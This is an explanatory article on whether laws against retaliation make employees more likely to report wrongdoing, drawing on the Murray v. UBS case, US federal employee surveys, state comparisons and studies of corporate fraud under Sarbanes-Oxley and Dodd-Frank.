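# Do laws against retaliation make people more likely to report wrongdoing?

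## How are anti-retaliation laws supposed to increase reporting?

A whistleblower is someone who learns of wrongdoing through work and reports it to someone who can act on it. Reporting is internal when it stays inside the organisation, for example with a manager or a compliance office, and external when it goes to a regulator, another authority or the public. Retaliation is harm done to a person because of a report, and it ranges from dismissal and blacklisting to prosecution. Many countries now have anti-retaliation protection, meaning legal rules that forbid such harm and give victims a remedy. In the United States, a 1989 act covers most federal employees and a 2002 act covers employees of publicly traded companies. A 2019 directive requires European Union member states to have such rules too. Legislators want victims to be treated fairly, but they also expect workers to report more when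 they have less to fear.

According to *Internal Reporting*, a guide from the business-ethics group Ethical Systems, the great majority of employees who speak up tell someone within the organisation and don't want it to get bad publicity. Employees tend to report externally after the organisation punishes or discourages internal reports.

Trevor Murray's case against the Swiss bank UBS has the usual elements of a retaliation dispute. Murray joined UBS as a strategist in 2011 and wrote research on bonds backed by commercial mortgages, which US securities rules required him to do independently of the bank's traders. According to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit's *Murray v. UBS Sec., LLC* (2025), he told a supervisor in December 2011 and January 2012 that two traders were asking him for reports that supported their business strategies, and UBS dismissed him about a month after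 the second complaint. UBS attributed the dismissal to a cost-cutting campaign that eliminated thousands of jobs, according to Claims Journal's *Supreme Court Declines Bid to Revive UBS Whistleblower’s Jury Award* (2025). Murray brought a retaliation claim, which a whistleblower uses to seek a remedy for being punished. The claim is separate from the original report, and a court can decide it without settling whether the traders broke the rules.

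One argument for legal protection, published by the House Education and Workforce Committee Democrats, is that almost all the benefits of a disclosure go to people other than the whistleblower, such as members of the public who get safer products. The whistleblower bears most of the harm. A worker who weighs only personal consequences will therefore often keep quiet even when a report would do a great deal of good. According to the National Law Review, when Congress wrote the 2002 act after the accounting fraud at the energy company Enron, it wanted to break what it called a "corporate code of silence".

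### The parts of a statute

A typical statute specifies whom it covers, which reports count, who must receive them, what each side must prove, how long a worker has to bring a retaliation claim, and what the worker gets if the claim succeeds. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 specifies all six. *Sarbanes Oxley Act (SOX)*, from the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), gives the text. OSHA is the agency that first investigates claims under the act.

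Anti-retaliation laws differ in whom they protect. Sarbanes-Oxley covers employees of companies with publicly traded securities, of subsidiaries in those companies' consolidated accounts, and of credit rating agencies. According to *Whistleblower Protections* (2026), the 1989 law for federal employees covers current and former executive branch employees and applicants for jobs there, but not political appointees, postal workers or uniformed members of the military. An older reference table of state laws, *Whistleblower Statutes*, lists Georgia and Idaho as protecting only public employees, and Michigan and Minnesota as also protecting private employees.

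Protection depends as much on the subject of the report as on the job of the person who makes it. Under Sarbanes-Oxley, the report must concern mail, wire, bank or securities fraud, a violation of Securities and Exchange Commission rules, or a violation of federal law on fraud against shareholders. The act's reasonable-belief standard protects a mistaken report if the employee had reasonable grounds to believe it. But the act does not protect a report on another subject, even if it is true and serious. *Sarbanes-Oxley's Structural Model to Encourage Corporate Whistleblowers* (Moberly, 2006) describes how administrative judges at the Department of Labor dismissed claims from workers who had reported underpayment of staff, racial discrimination or environmental violations. The 1989 law covers more subjects, including gross mismanagement, gross waste of funds and abuse of authority.

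Sarbanes-Oxley also names the recipients: a federal regulator or law enforcement agency, a member or committee of Congress, or a person with authority to supervise the employee or to investigate misconduct for the employer. It does not include newspapers. Some states have had stricter rules about whom to tell first. Maine, in the older table, required most workers to tell a supervisor first and allow a reasonable time to fix the problem. Moberly thought that protection for telling a supervisor was of limited use when the supervisor had reasons to hide the wrongdoing. His example was Sherron Watkins, who in 2001 warned Enron's chief executive, Kenneth Lay, about the company's accounts. Lay gave the inquiry to a law firm that had approved many of the transactions, and the board was told that there was nothing to worry about.

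Most of the argument in Murray's case concerned the burden of proof. Sarbanes-Oxley uses a contributing-factor test, which *Unfulfilled Expectations* (Moberly, 2007) describes in two steps. The worker first has to show only that the report more likely than not played some part in the employer's action, a standard called preponderance of the evidence. The employer then loses unless it has clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard, that it would have done the same without the report. Both steps are more favorable to the worker than the rules in some other US employment laws, which require proof that the employer would not have acted without the worker's complaint.

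Courts still disagreed about what "contributing" means. A jury found for Murray in 2017, but in 2022 the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, Connecticut and Vermont, threw out the verdict because the trial judge had not required the jury to find "retaliatory intent". The Supreme Court unanimously reversed that ruling in February 2024. According to SCOTUSblog's *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC*, it held that a whistleblower must prove that the report was a contributing factor in the dismissal, but need not prove retaliatory intent. A year later the Second Circuit threw out the verdict again, this time because the trial judge had told the jury that a contributing factor is one that "tended to affect in any way" the dismissal. Two of the three judges held that the report must actually have helped cause the dismissal. If a company consults its lawyers before dismissing a whistleblower,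 they explained, the report has affected how the dismissal happens but may not be part of the reason for it. The third judge dissented, and courts in ten other circuits had described the test in much the same words as the trial judge.

Filing deadlines vary more than any other part of these laws. Sarbanes-Oxley now gives workers 180 days to file with the Department of Labor after the retaliation or after learning of it. The limit was 90 days when Moberly wrote, and he considered that too short for someone who has just lost a job and has to find a lawyer. In the older table of state laws, limits range from ten days, for a Colorado state employee's complaint to the personnel board, to two years in Hawaii. Under Sarbanes-Oxley, a worker can take the claim to federal court and have a jury trial if the Department of Labor has not made a final decision after 180 days and the worker did not cause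 the delay in bad faith.

An employee who wins a retaliation case under Sarbanes-Oxley is entitled to "all relief necessary to make the employee whole." That means the old job back with the same seniority, lost pay with interest, and compensation for special damages, including legal fees. The law adds no punitive damages. Some states went further; Massachusetts, for example, offered three times the lost pay. Murray's jury award came to $903,300, which the law firm Miller Nash breaks down into $653,300 in back pay and $250,000 for non-economic harm. His legal fees and costs came to another $1.77 million, nearly twice the award, so a rule that makes the losing employer pay them may decide whether a dismissed worker can afford to sue. The appeals court overturned the award in the second appeal. A judge ordered a full retrial in February 2026 (Law360, *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC et al*), and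 the two sides settled the next month, 14 years after Murray first sued (Bloomberg Law, *UBS Settles With Ex-Strategist Who Claimed to Be Whistleblower*, 2026).

### Compensation and deterrence

A law like this could raise reporting by two routes. It can compensate the victim, so that retaliation costs the worker less when it comes. Or it can deter the employer, so that retaliation comes less often. A simple formula keeps the two apart. Before deciding whether to report, a worker faces an expected uncompensated loss of

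r × L × (1 − a × w × c)

where r is the chance that the employer retaliates, L the loss if it does, a the chance that the victim brings a claim, w the chance of winning it, and c the share of the loss that a winner recovers. With no law at all the expected loss is simply r × L. With a law, the victim gets back c × L, but only after bringing a claim and winning it, so on average the fraction a × w × c of the loss returns. Compensation works through those three terms and deterrence works through r.

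The numbers in this example are illustrative and don't come from any study. Suppose a worker has a 40% chance of suffering retaliation (r = 0.4) and would lose $500,000 in pay and prospects if it happened. Half of victims bring a claim (a = 0.5), a fifth of claimants win (w = 0.2), and winners recover 60% of what they lost (c = 0.6). Without the law, the expected loss is $200,000. Multiplying a, w and c gives 0.06, so compensation reduces the expected loss by only 6%, to $188,000. If the law also makes employers more careful, and r falls to 0.3, the expected loss drops to $141,000.

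In this example, most of the drop from $200,000 to $141,000 comes from deterrence. For compensation alone to produce the same drop, with a and c unchanged, about 98% of claims would have to succeed. Some records also show a win rate (the share of retaliation claims decided for the whistleblower) well below one in five. Moberly found a rate of 3.6% at the first administrative stage in Sarbanes-Oxley's first three years, not counting settlements as wins.

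Weak remedies also affect how employers behave, because the terms that make compensation small make damages a weak deterrent. With the same numbers, an employer that retaliates can expect to pay a × w × c × L in damages, which is $30,000, plus its own legal costs. A company that stands to lose millions if a fraud comes to light may consider that a small expense.

Other penalties could make up some of the difference. Moberly noted that US federal law allows up to ten years in prison for retaliating against someone who gives a law enforcement officer truthful information about a federal crime. By contrast, the older table of state laws lists a maximum civil fine of $500 in Michigan. Bad publicity and the cost of years in court may worry a company more than either penalty, and even employers that win face both. So the drop in r from 0.4 to 0.3 is an assumption, and we need evidence to know whether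 real laws produce anything like it.

The formula also omits the cost of bringing a claim, though a worker who loses may owe a lawyer a great deal. It ignores delay, though money that arrives after ten years doesn't help a worker pay rent now. And it leaves out people's reasons for reporting. They report because they think the wrongdoing is serious and expect someone to stop it, and in some places because a reward programme pays them a share of the money recovered. A worker reports when those reasons outweigh the expected loss, so cutting that loss from $200,000 to $188,000 changes the decision only for people whose reasons were already almost strong enough.

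Fear may not be the main obstacle to reporting. In a 2024 survey by the consultancy EY, 38% of respondents said they had not reported concerns because they felt nobody would act on them, while 35% worried about their careers and 30% about their safety. A law against retaliation does not directly address the belief that nobody will act on a report.

### Knowing the law and believing in it

Whether a worker reports depends on what they believe the value of each term in the formula to be. A worker who has never heard of the law will act as though a × w × c were zero, whatever protection the law offers. Many people don't know about these laws. *Increase in awareness of whistleblowing legislation* (2025), from the New Zealand Office of the Ombudsman, reports a poll in which only 36% of people knew of the country's whistleblower law, a record high. Moberly cited US surveys in which most employees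 were unaware of the protection they might have. He added that even a well-informed worker would struggle to predict whether a given report qualified for protection, since that could depend on the state, the industry and the type of misconduct.

People can know of the law without trusting it. In the New Zealand poll, 84% said they would report serious wrongdoing to their employer, but only 48% thought they would be safe if they did. Managers and staff can also see the same protections differently. In EY's survey, about a third of senior managers said whistleblowers now had more protection from retaliation, compared with 14% of employees.

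The law can also deter employers from retaliating even when workers do not know about it, because employers have lawyers and will usually know the law. But reporting rises only if workers notice that retaliation has become rarer, and they mostly hear about the bad cases. The Office of the Ombudsman's *Ombudsman survey participants raise job losses, bullying and harassment* (2026) describes a second New Zealand poll in which more than half of the people who said they had made a protected disclosure felt they had suffered retaliation, and 29% said they had lost their job as a result. These are people's own accounts, from about 9% of respondents. Nobody checked them against the employers' version, and colleagues who hear such accounts cannot check them either.

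Workers can also believe that a law protects them more than it does. Dworkin (2007), in *SOX and Whistleblowing*, argued that Sarbanes-Oxley gives "the illusion of protection" without effectively providing it, and predicted from research on earlier laws that it was unlikely to increase reporting. These two claims are somewhat in tension. If workers believed the illusion, more of them would report, at least until they saw what happened to the first ones who did. Dworkin's prediction requires workers either to recognize that the law doesn't effectively protect them or not to know about it.

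### Why counts of reports can mislead

Comparing the number of reports before and after a law comes into force can be misleading, because that number depends on both how much wrongdoing people observe and what share of it they report. A good law should reduce the first and raise the second. Suppose that workers in some industry observe 1,000 cases of wrongdoing a year and report 30% of them, which makes 300 reports. A new law raises the share to 40%. Managers, knowing that staff are now more likely to report them, commit fewer offences, and observed cases fall to 750. There are still 300 reports, even though the law has both reduced wrongdoing and made people more likely to report it. If wrongdoing had fallen any further, the number of reports would have dropped, and a critic could have called the law a failure.

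An increase in reports is also hard to interpret. The New Zealand Ombudsman, one of the bodies to which people there can report wrongdoing, saw such cases rise by more than 300% after a revised law took effect in 2022. The Chief Ombudsman, John Allen, suggested that several things may have contributed, including the new law's wider definition of serious wrongdoing, its additional avenues for reporting and protection, more news coverage of whistleblowing, and workers' greater awareness of their rights. Only some of these explanations involve protection from retaliation, and a wider definition raises the count even if nobody behaves differently.

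More recently, the two New Zealand polls and the Ombudsman's own count have moved in opposite directions. In the 2025 poll, 31% of respondents had seen serious wrongdoing at work, and half of those had reported it. In 2026, 24% had seen it and 37% of those had reported it. The share of all respondents who had reported something therefore fell from about 16% to about 9%. Meanwhile, the Ombudsman's count rose from 287 in 2024/25 to an expected total of more than 320 in 2025/26. Most reports go to employers, so the Ombudsman's small part of the total can grow while the total shrinks. Polls like these also vary from year to year. Still, someone who had only the Ombudsman's figures would have concluded that New Zealanders were becoming more willing to report wrongdoing.

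Researchers have found several imperfect ways around the problem. Surveys ask workers whether they saw wrongdoing and whether they reported it, which shows how many people had something to report but relies on memory and candour. Studies of known frauds trace who first exposed each one and compare the share exposed by insiders before and after a law, though they miss every fraud that stayed hidden. Natural experiments use a change outside the subjects' control, such as a new law in only some states, and estimate its effect by comparing the places that changed with those that did not. In laboratory experiments, researchers control the opportunity to cheat and the penalty for speaking up, so they know exactly how much wrongdoing there was to report, but participants risk a few dollars rather than a career. Records of retaliation claims, such as the more than 700 decisions that Moberly collected,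 contain nothing about people who kept silent, but they help to estimate w.

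## Did public employees report more once the law protected them?

The US Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal workers' appeals against dismissal and retaliation, surveyed thousands of federal employees about wrongdoing and retaliation in 1980, 1983, 1992 and 2010. Of those who had seen wrongdoing, 30% reported it in both 1980 and 1983. Congress strengthened the law in 1989, and by 1992 the figure was 50%. Other answers in the same surveys make this increase weaker evidence that protection works than it first appears.

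### What Congress changed

Congress passed its first whistleblower law in 1778, after two naval officers suffered retaliation for reporting their commander's mistreatment of prisoners, according to *Whistleblower Protections*. Civil servants were not protected until the Civil Service Reform Act of 1978, which forbade federal managers to punish an employee for disclosing illegal conduct, poor management, serious waste of public money, misuse of authority or a major threat to people's health or safety. The employee needed only a reasonable belief that the disclosure showed one of these problems, as later under Sarbanes-Oxley. Supporters expected the law to increase disclosures. Senator Robert Dole said the whistleblowing amendment would encourage employees to disclose illegality and waste "without the fear of reprisal", according to the Merit Systems Protection Board's *Blowing the Whistle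 in the Federal Government* (1984).

The Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 dealt mainly with enforcement. It made the Office of Special Counsel, which investigates retaliation against federal employees, independent of the Merit Systems Protection Board. According to GAO, Congress's audit agency, the act also lowered employees' burden of proof and let more of them take a case to the Board for an independent hearing if the Special Counsel did not get them relief.

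Court rulings then narrowed the protection. In 2001 a federal appeals court held that telling a wrongdoer about their own misconduct is not a "disclosure", because the wrongdoer already knows about it (Merit Systems Protection Board, *Blowing the Whistle*, 2011). A worker who complained to a supervisor about the supervisor's own conduct therefore had no protection until the Whistleblower Protection Enhancement Act of 2012 removed that exception. The exception mattered because immediate supervisors receive more reports than anyone else with the power to act on them.

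### The four surveys

The Merit Systems Protection Board sent questionnaires to random samples of employees, and between 58% and 66% replied. The 1980 survey covered 15 departments and agencies, and the later ones covered most of the executive branch. Employees were asked whether they had personally observed illegal or wasteful activity in the past 12 months, or had direct evidence of it. Rumours and newspaper stories did not count. The activities ranged from taking bribes to waste caused by a badly managed program, which was the most common answer. The figures below come from the 1984 and 2011 reports and the Board's *Whistleblowing in the Federal Government* (1993).

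| | 1980 | 1983 | 1992 | 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completed questionnaires | 8,592 | 4,897 | 13,432 | 42,020 |
| Employees who saw wrongdoing in the past year | 45% | 23% | 18% | 11% |
| Of those, share who reported it | 30% | 30% | 50% | no comparable figure |
| Of those, share who told anyone, including family and coworkers | no figure | no figure | 60% | 65% |
| Reporters whose identity became known | 76% | 59% | 53% | 43% |
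| Identified reporters who described retaliation or threats of it | 20% | 24% | 37% | 36% |

The 1978 act was already in force for the first two surveys, so they can't show its initial effect, but they suggest that it didn't have more effect as employees got used to it. In the 14 agencies that both surveys covered, 70% of witnesses kept quiet in 1980 and 69% in 1983. The share of silent witnesses who gave fear of retaliation as a reason rose from 20% to 37%. The most common reason in both years, at 53%, was a belief that nothing would be done. The Board concluded that the protections "by themselves, have not met all the stated expectations of Congress".

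These two surveys again show how a count of reports can mislead. In the same 14 agencies, the share of employees who saw wrongdoing fell from 45% in 1980 to 25% in 1983. The share of all employees who reported something therefore fell from about 14% to about 8%, although witnesses were just as willing to report as before. Part of the fall in observed wrongdoing probably came from a change in the questionnaire. In 1980 employees marked which of ten listed activities they had seen, while in 1983 they first answered yes or no to one general question. The Board thought such differences had some influence but were unlikely to explain so large a drop on their own.

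The 1992 and 2010 figures are also not directly comparable, because the 65% for 2010 includes people who told only relatives, friends or coworkers, and the 50% for 1992 leaves them out. If they are counted in both years, reporting rose only from 60% to 65%. The share of witnesses who told their immediate supervisor fell from 36% to 33%, and the share who went to their agency's inspector general, an internal watchdog, fell from 5.6% to 5.1%. Slightly more told union representatives or recipients in the category "other". Nearly all the measured gain in reporting over these three decades thus came between 1983 and 1992.

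The Board surveyed employees again in 2016, four years after the latest act. According to the Whistleblowers Blog's *Growing number of federal employees report an increase in discrimination*, the Board reported that complaints about personnel practices had risen from 2,415 to 4,124, perhaps because agencies had done more to educate their staff. These complaints are about how agencies treated employees, so they don't show whether more witnesses reported wrongdoing.

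### Did the 1989 act cause the increase?

In *Can Laws Protect Whistle-Blowers?*, Miceli, Rehg, Near and Ryan (1999) treated changes in federal law as a natural experiment and compared surveys from before and after them. According to the Board's figures, the share of witnesses who reported wrongdoing rose by 20 percentage points between 1983 and 1992. Retaliation against identified reporters also rose by 13 points, and the share of reporters who stayed unidentified rose from 41% to 47%.

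This comparison had no control group. Federal workers outside the 1989 act, such as postal employees, could have served as one, but the Board left the Postal Service out of its 1992 sample. It is therefore hard to separate the act's effect from that of other changes in those nine years. For example, the Board pointed to new agency programs that encouraged staff to identify problems and help solve them.

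Some of the increase could have occurred because fewer employees saw wrongdoing. In 1983, 23 of every 100 employees saw wrongdoing and about 7 reported it. By 1992, only 18 saw any. If the drop of five came entirely from people who would have seen something minor and kept quiet, the same 7 reporters would make up 39% of witnesses, even if no one had become more willing to report. That would account for almost half of the increase.

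The wording of the questions may account for more. In 1983 witnesses said yes or no to whether they had reported the activity "to any individual or group". In 1992 they were given a list of possible recipients, from family members to Congress, and marked all that applied. Someone who had mentioned a problem to the boss might not think of that as a report until they saw "immediate supervisor" on a list. The size of this effect is unknown, but it may not be small, because the share of employees who said they had seen wrongdoing dropped sharply when the Board stopped opening with a list in 1983.

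The reasons people gave for staying silent don't suggest that the act had an effect either. If it had made employees less afraid, those who were silent mainly out of fear would have started to report, and fear would have become a less common reason among those who still didn't. Across the government, 34% of silent witnesses cited fear of retaliation in 1983, and 33% did in 1992. The share who thought nothing would be done also barely changed, from 61% to 59%.

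Fear seems to keep some people quiet. In 1983, witnesses with more than 30 years of service, many of whom could have retired, reported 42% of the time, while no group with shorter service exceeded 31%. But long-serving employees are also more likely to hold senior posts, where pointing out problems is part of the job.

A more serious difficulty is that few employees knew much about the law. In 1992, 87% of witnesses said their agency had never specifically told them what rights they had if they suffered retaliation, and only a third knew "some" or "a lot" about the actions they could take. Witnesses who reported were no more likely to have been told by their agency than those who stayed silent. The Board also found that witnesses who believed their rights would help them were no more likely to report than those who did not. Only witnesses who both knew their rights very well and had considerable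 faith in them reported more. The legal protection may have encouraged them to report, but they may also have looked up their rights after deciding to do so.

Employees knew much more about their rights by 2010. In 1992, 79% of all employees said their agency had not informed them of their rights, while in 2010, 55% agreed that it had and only 24% disagreed. The questions differed somewhat, but the improvement is too large for wording to explain. Even so, employees reported wrongdoing to supervisors and inspectors general at about the same rate as before. Among employees who had received the information, 74% considered the protections adequate, compared with 14% of those who said their agency had not educated them. Agencies that explain people's rights may also treat whistleblowers better, so the training may not account for the whole difference.

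The 1989 act may still have helped. The Board suggested that it signaled to employees that sharing information about problems was important, and such a message can spread among people who couldn't describe the law. But these answers are hard to reconcile with a large direct effect through employees who knew about their new rights and relied on them.

Employees seem to care both about getting wrongdoing corrected and about being protected from reprisal, and the survey in the Board's 2011 report gives little reason to rank one far above the other. The Board argued that an agency's culture affects disclosures more than legal redress does. Part of its evidence was a chart of what would encourage employees to report, in which 90% considered it important that something would be done about the problem and only 62% considered protection from reprisal important. The 62% is probably a mistake. In the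 report's appendix, the answers to the question about protection add up to only 77%, while the answers to comparable questions add up to about 100%. The gap disappears if the share who answered "somewhat important" was about 25%, not the 2.5% in the table. About 85% of employees would then have considered protection important. The share who called it "very important" was 59%, slightly more than the 57% who said the same about getting the problem corrected.

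### Retaliation and anonymity

The rate of retaliation could have risen after Congress strengthened the law in 1989 even if the law worked and no manager behaved any worse. The act may have persuaded people to come forward with information that was riskier to report. Reporters in 1992 would then include people who would have kept quiet in 1983 because they expected retaliation. We can't tell from the surveys how much of the increase came about in this way.

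The form of retaliation also changed. Among employees who described retaliation, the share who had received a poor appraisal rose from 21% in 1983 to 47% in 1992, while suspensions, demotions and transfers to worse jobs became less common. The Board suspected that managers had turned to methods that were harder to detect. If so, the law had deterred some of the worst retaliation without stopping the rest. Suspensions and demotions had become more common again by 2010, when 15% of those affected described each, compared with about 3% in 1992. However, only about 400 people in the 2010 survey described retaliation or threats, and the margin of error was about five points.

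All these surveys also leave out some of the people who suffered most, including some who resigned under pressure. The Board noted, when 9% of those 400 said they had lost their jobs, that the sample would have included fired employees only if they had returned to government work.

Few of the employees who described retaliation had much success in fighting it. In 1992, 43% took no action. Of those who did act, 45% said it got them into more trouble, 44% said it made no difference, and 9% said management had withdrawn the reprisal. Employees were more active in 2010, but only 9% complained to the Special Counsel and 4% filed an action with the Board. These rates are far below the 50% assumed in the previous section's illustrative calculation, and they mean that compensation reaches very few people, whatever the win rate.

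Anonymity seems to have protected reporters more than the law did. If we assume that unidentified reporters suffered no retaliation or threats, about 20% of all reporters did in 1992 and about 15% did in 2010. The risk for identified reporters hardly changed, so almost all of the drop came from more reporters remaining unidentified. Some of these "reporters" had told only a relative or a friend, which carries little risk, but that was true in both years.

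In 2010, four in five employees said it would be important that they could report without disclosing their identity. One inspector general told the Board that anonymity "makes retaliation nearly impossible". Another warned that wrongdoers can often work out who reported them from circumstantial evidence. Anonymity can also weaken a later retaliation claim, because the employee may have to show that managers knew who made the report. One inspector general therefore advised employees to let the office release their names if only a handful of people could have known the information. Managers would probably guess the source anyway, and releasing the name would give the employee proof that they knew.

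### Comparisons between states

State laws allow a comparison that the federal surveys did not, between workers who have the protection and workers who don't. *Explaining the Whistle-Blowing Process*, a review of research, covered a comparison of states with and without whistleblower statutes, along with studies of federal employees before and after a change in the law. It concluded that legal sanctions had been "singularly unsuccessful" in encouraging whistleblowing, and that organisations' own formal procedures seemed to have worked somewhat better. Comparisons between states can be misleading, though, because a state may pass a law after a scandal, and the scandal can change how willing people are to report whether or not the law has any effect.

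*Whistleblowing Policies in American States* (2019), which describes itself as the first comprehensive study of state-level whistleblowing provisions, draws on legal documents and people's attitudes. Attitudes can show whether people trust a statute, but they are weak evidence of whether witnesses report more because of it.

Goel and Nelson (2014), in *Whistleblower laws and exposed corruption in the United States*, built an internet-based measure of awareness of each state's whistleblower laws and compared it with the amount of corruption observed there. States with more awareness had more observed corruption in every version of the statistical model they tried. They interpret this as evidence that awareness helps to expose corruption that would otherwise have stayed hidden.

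Causation could also run the other way. A state with many corruption scandals will produce more news stories, legal advice and official web pages about whistleblowing, which would raise an internet-based measure of awareness even if no additional worker came forward. Active prosecutors and newspapers could increase both awareness and the exposure of corruption. Observed corruption also depends on both how much corruption there is and how much of it comes to light. Goel and Nelson's result fits the theory that awareness makes people report more, and a negative correlation would have counted against it. But a state government can't use the result to estimate how much more corruption it would uncover by publicising its law.

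### Who enforces the protection now

Since 2025 the federal government has been moving some employees out of the system that the 1989 act set up. On his first day back in office, President Trump revived a first-term plan to reclassify career employees who work on policy. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, published the final rule in February 2026. The rule, which took effect on March 9, created a job category called Schedule Policy/Career. The president also signed an executive order removing job protections from certain "policy" employees, according to Law360's *Trump Signs Order Stripping 'Policy' Employee Protections*.

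The rule removes statutory protection from jobs by placing them in a category that the existing statute exempts. The Congressional Research Service's *Schedule Policy/Career* explains that the ban on whistleblower retaliation and other prohibited practices does not cover jobs of a "confidential, policy-determining, policy-making, or policy-advocating character". The Federation of American Scientists notes that the affected employees can no longer appeal to the Board and that agencies can in effect dismiss them at will.

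Retaliation against Schedule Policy/Career employees is still forbidden. But under OPM's template for agencies' internal policies, *Prohibited Personnel Practices for Schedule Policy/Career Employees* (2026), they cannot ask the Special Counsel to correct it. Each agency must enforce the ban on its own managers. OPM's director, Scott Kupor, defended the arrangement in Bloomberg Government's *Trump Eases Path to Firing Federal Workers in Landmark Rule*, saying that "the whistleblower protections are there". The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, argued in *Congress Can Shield Whistleblowers from Schedule Policy/Career* that without independent enforcement these protections will be "merely symbolic".

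The critics have the stronger argument. Reclassified employees lose the independent investigator and the hearing before a separate body, two of the main protections Congress added in 1989. Their own agency will now decide whether it retaliated against them. The surveys provide little evidence that many employees used the outside bodies, but the possibility of an outside investigation may have restrained managers.

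Employees who keep their old status face changes too. In July 2026 OPM finalised four regulations that move several types of appeal from the Board to OPM (Wagner, *OPM finalizes rules expanding its power over RIFs, employee appeals*, 2026). OPM has also proposed much wider use of nondisclosure agreements, and Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi expressed "serious concern" about the effect on whistleblowers (Wagner, *NDA proposal for feds draws scrutiny on Capitol Hill*, 2026). In September, Democrats from Virginia introduced a bill to strengthen protection (Wagner, *Bill would let federal whistleblowers sue if disciplined over violating NDAs*, 2026).

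The Senate confirmed several nominees to oversight and workforce agencies in August 2026, but some of these agencies had lost staff or powers under the administration, according to *Key oversight and federal workforce nominees confirmed by Senate* (Newhouse, 2026). The Justice Department fired Liz Oyer as pardon attorney after she refused to recommend restoring the actor Mel Gibson's gun rights. She called the Merit Systems Protection Board (MSPB) "a dead end" and sued for reinstatement in September (Wagner, *Former pardon atty calls MSPB ‘a dead end,’ sues for reinstatement*, 2026).

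Researchers could use the reclassification to get the comparison group that the 1992 survey lacked. They could ask reclassified employees and colleagues in similar jobs the same questions over several years, and see whether reporting falls only among those who have lost outside enforcement. The government picks jobs to reclassify for their influence on policy, so the two groups would differ from the start, and researchers would need to compare changes within each group. They would also need answers from before March 2026, or at least employees' recollections of that period.

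## Did Sarbanes-Oxley and Dodd-Frank bring more corporate insiders forward?

Congress has passed two major laws to encourage corporate insiders to report wrongdoing, each after a financial disaster. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protected employees who reported fraud but paid them nothing. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 added financial rewards. Researchers have found little sign that Sarbanes-Oxley's protections made employees more likely to expose large frauds. The evidence that rewards work is stronger, but most of it comes from an older law, the False Claims Act, which pays people who expose fraud against the federal government.

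### What Sarbanes-Oxley offered

Before 2002, federal law protected private-sector whistleblowers mainly in particular industries, often for reports about health and safety. Moberly (2012), in *Sarbanes-Oxley's Whistleblower Provisions*, recounts that after Sherron Watkins warned Enron's chief executive about accounting fraud, her supervisor, Andrew Fastow, tried to fire her. The company asked its outside lawyers whether it could dismiss someone for such a report, and they replied that neither Texas law nor any federal statute protected her. Senators were outraged when they saw the lawyers' letter.

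Sarbanes-Oxley closed that gap with the ban on retaliation that Trevor Murray later relied on against UBS. It also required audit committees, which are made up of independent directors on the board, to have a procedure for handling complaints about accounting and auditing, and to let employees submit them anonymously. *SOX and Whistleblowing* reports that most companies responded by hiring an outside firm to run a hotline. Moberly had predicted in 2006 that these channels would do more for reporting than the ban on retaliation, because they bypass executives who might keep bad news from the board.

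### Who exposed fraud before and after 2002

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied 216 alleged frauds that came to light at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. They started from shareholder lawsuits and dropped the weak ones, such as those that courts dismissed or that settled for less than $3 million. For each remaining case, they searched about 800 news articles to find out who first revealed the fraud. They credit the Enron case to the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal*, not to Watkins, because they wanted to identify whoever started the chain of events that exposed a fraud.

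The company's management or board revealed the fraud in 64 of the 216 cases. Employees exposed 26 of the other 152, or 17%, which was more than any other group. Auditors exposed 16, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, exposed 10. But the employees' share fell from 18% before Sarbanes-Oxley to 13% after it. Dyck and his coauthors concluded that the Act's protection had not made employees more willing to come forward.

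The drop is too small to show that the Act backfired. Judging from the published percentages, only about 38 of the 152 cases came to light after the Act, and employees exposed about five of them. If employees had exposed two more, their share would have stayed at 18%.

The employees' share also depends on how many frauds others expose. Auditors exposed 6% of the frauds before the Act and 24% after it. New rules had given them more responsibility for finding fraud, and they had seen from the collapse of Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, what could happen if they missed it. Without the cases that auditors exposed, the employees' share falls only from about 19% to about 17%.

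The study is also poorly suited to detecting internal reports, the kind that the Act encouraged most. If an employee told the audit committee about a fraud and the board then announced it, the study would probably count the case as one that the company itself revealed. At WorldCom, another company with a huge accounting fraud, for example, the internal investigator Cynthia Cooper reported the chief financial officer to the board, which dismissed him and not her. The Act could have made such reports more common without increasing the number of cases that the study attributes to employees.

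Still, the result makes a very large effect on external reporting unlikely. Employees exposed five of the later frauds. At the earlier share of 18%, they would have exposed about seven, and if the Act had doubled that number, we would expect about 14.

Dyck and colleagues suggest several reasons why protection might have so little effect. A law can protect a whistleblower's current job, but it can't stop colleagues from shunning them or make managers promote them. And the right to return to a job is useless if the company goes bankrupt once the fraud comes out. In 37% of the employee cases, the whistleblower concealed their identity. Among those whose names became public, 82% lost their jobs, quit under pressure or saw their responsibilities change significantly. That percentage is based on only 17 people, most of whom came forward before the Act.

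### Ten years of Sarbanes-Oxley

By 2012 Moberly could draw on several other sources, with conflicting results. The Ethics Resource Center, a nonprofit that regularly surveys private-sector employees, found that 64% of those who saw misconduct in 2003 reported it. The figure fell to 53% in 2005 and then rose to 65% by 2011, the highest in the survey's history. If the Act caused the later increase, it is hard to explain why reporting fell so sharply in its first few years. Companies may have needed time to build the complaint channels and ethics programs that the Act encouraged. In companies with strong ethics programs, 83% of witnesses reported what they saw. But companies that take ethics seriously probably also treat whistleblowers better in other ways.

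In surveys by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, the share of fraud detections that came from employees fell from about 26% in 2002 to roughly 20% in 2010. As with the corporate fraud cases, this share can fall even if employees report just as much, because other people detect more.

In one experiment, researchers gave financial professionals a hypothetical case of accounting fraud and told only some of them about Sarbanes-Oxley's protections. Those who were told were far more likely to say they would report the fraud, even when the scenario made retaliation probable. Unlike the surveys, the experiment separates the effect of the protections from that of everything else that changed in 2002. But the evidence is weaker because participants risked nothing by saying they would report.

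The 2008 financial crisis tested the Act. Eileen Foster, who led fraud investigations at the mortgage lender Countrywide, and at least 30 other employees say they told company officers about systematic fraud. Richard Bowen, a vice president at Citigroup, says he warned its officers and directors about the bank's mortgages. A journalist who searched court and administrative records for retaliation claims found more than 60 people at 20 financial institutions with similar stories. Such records leave out colleagues who stayed silent, but they suggest that a shortage of warnings wasn't the only problem, because companies and regulators often ignored the warnings they received.

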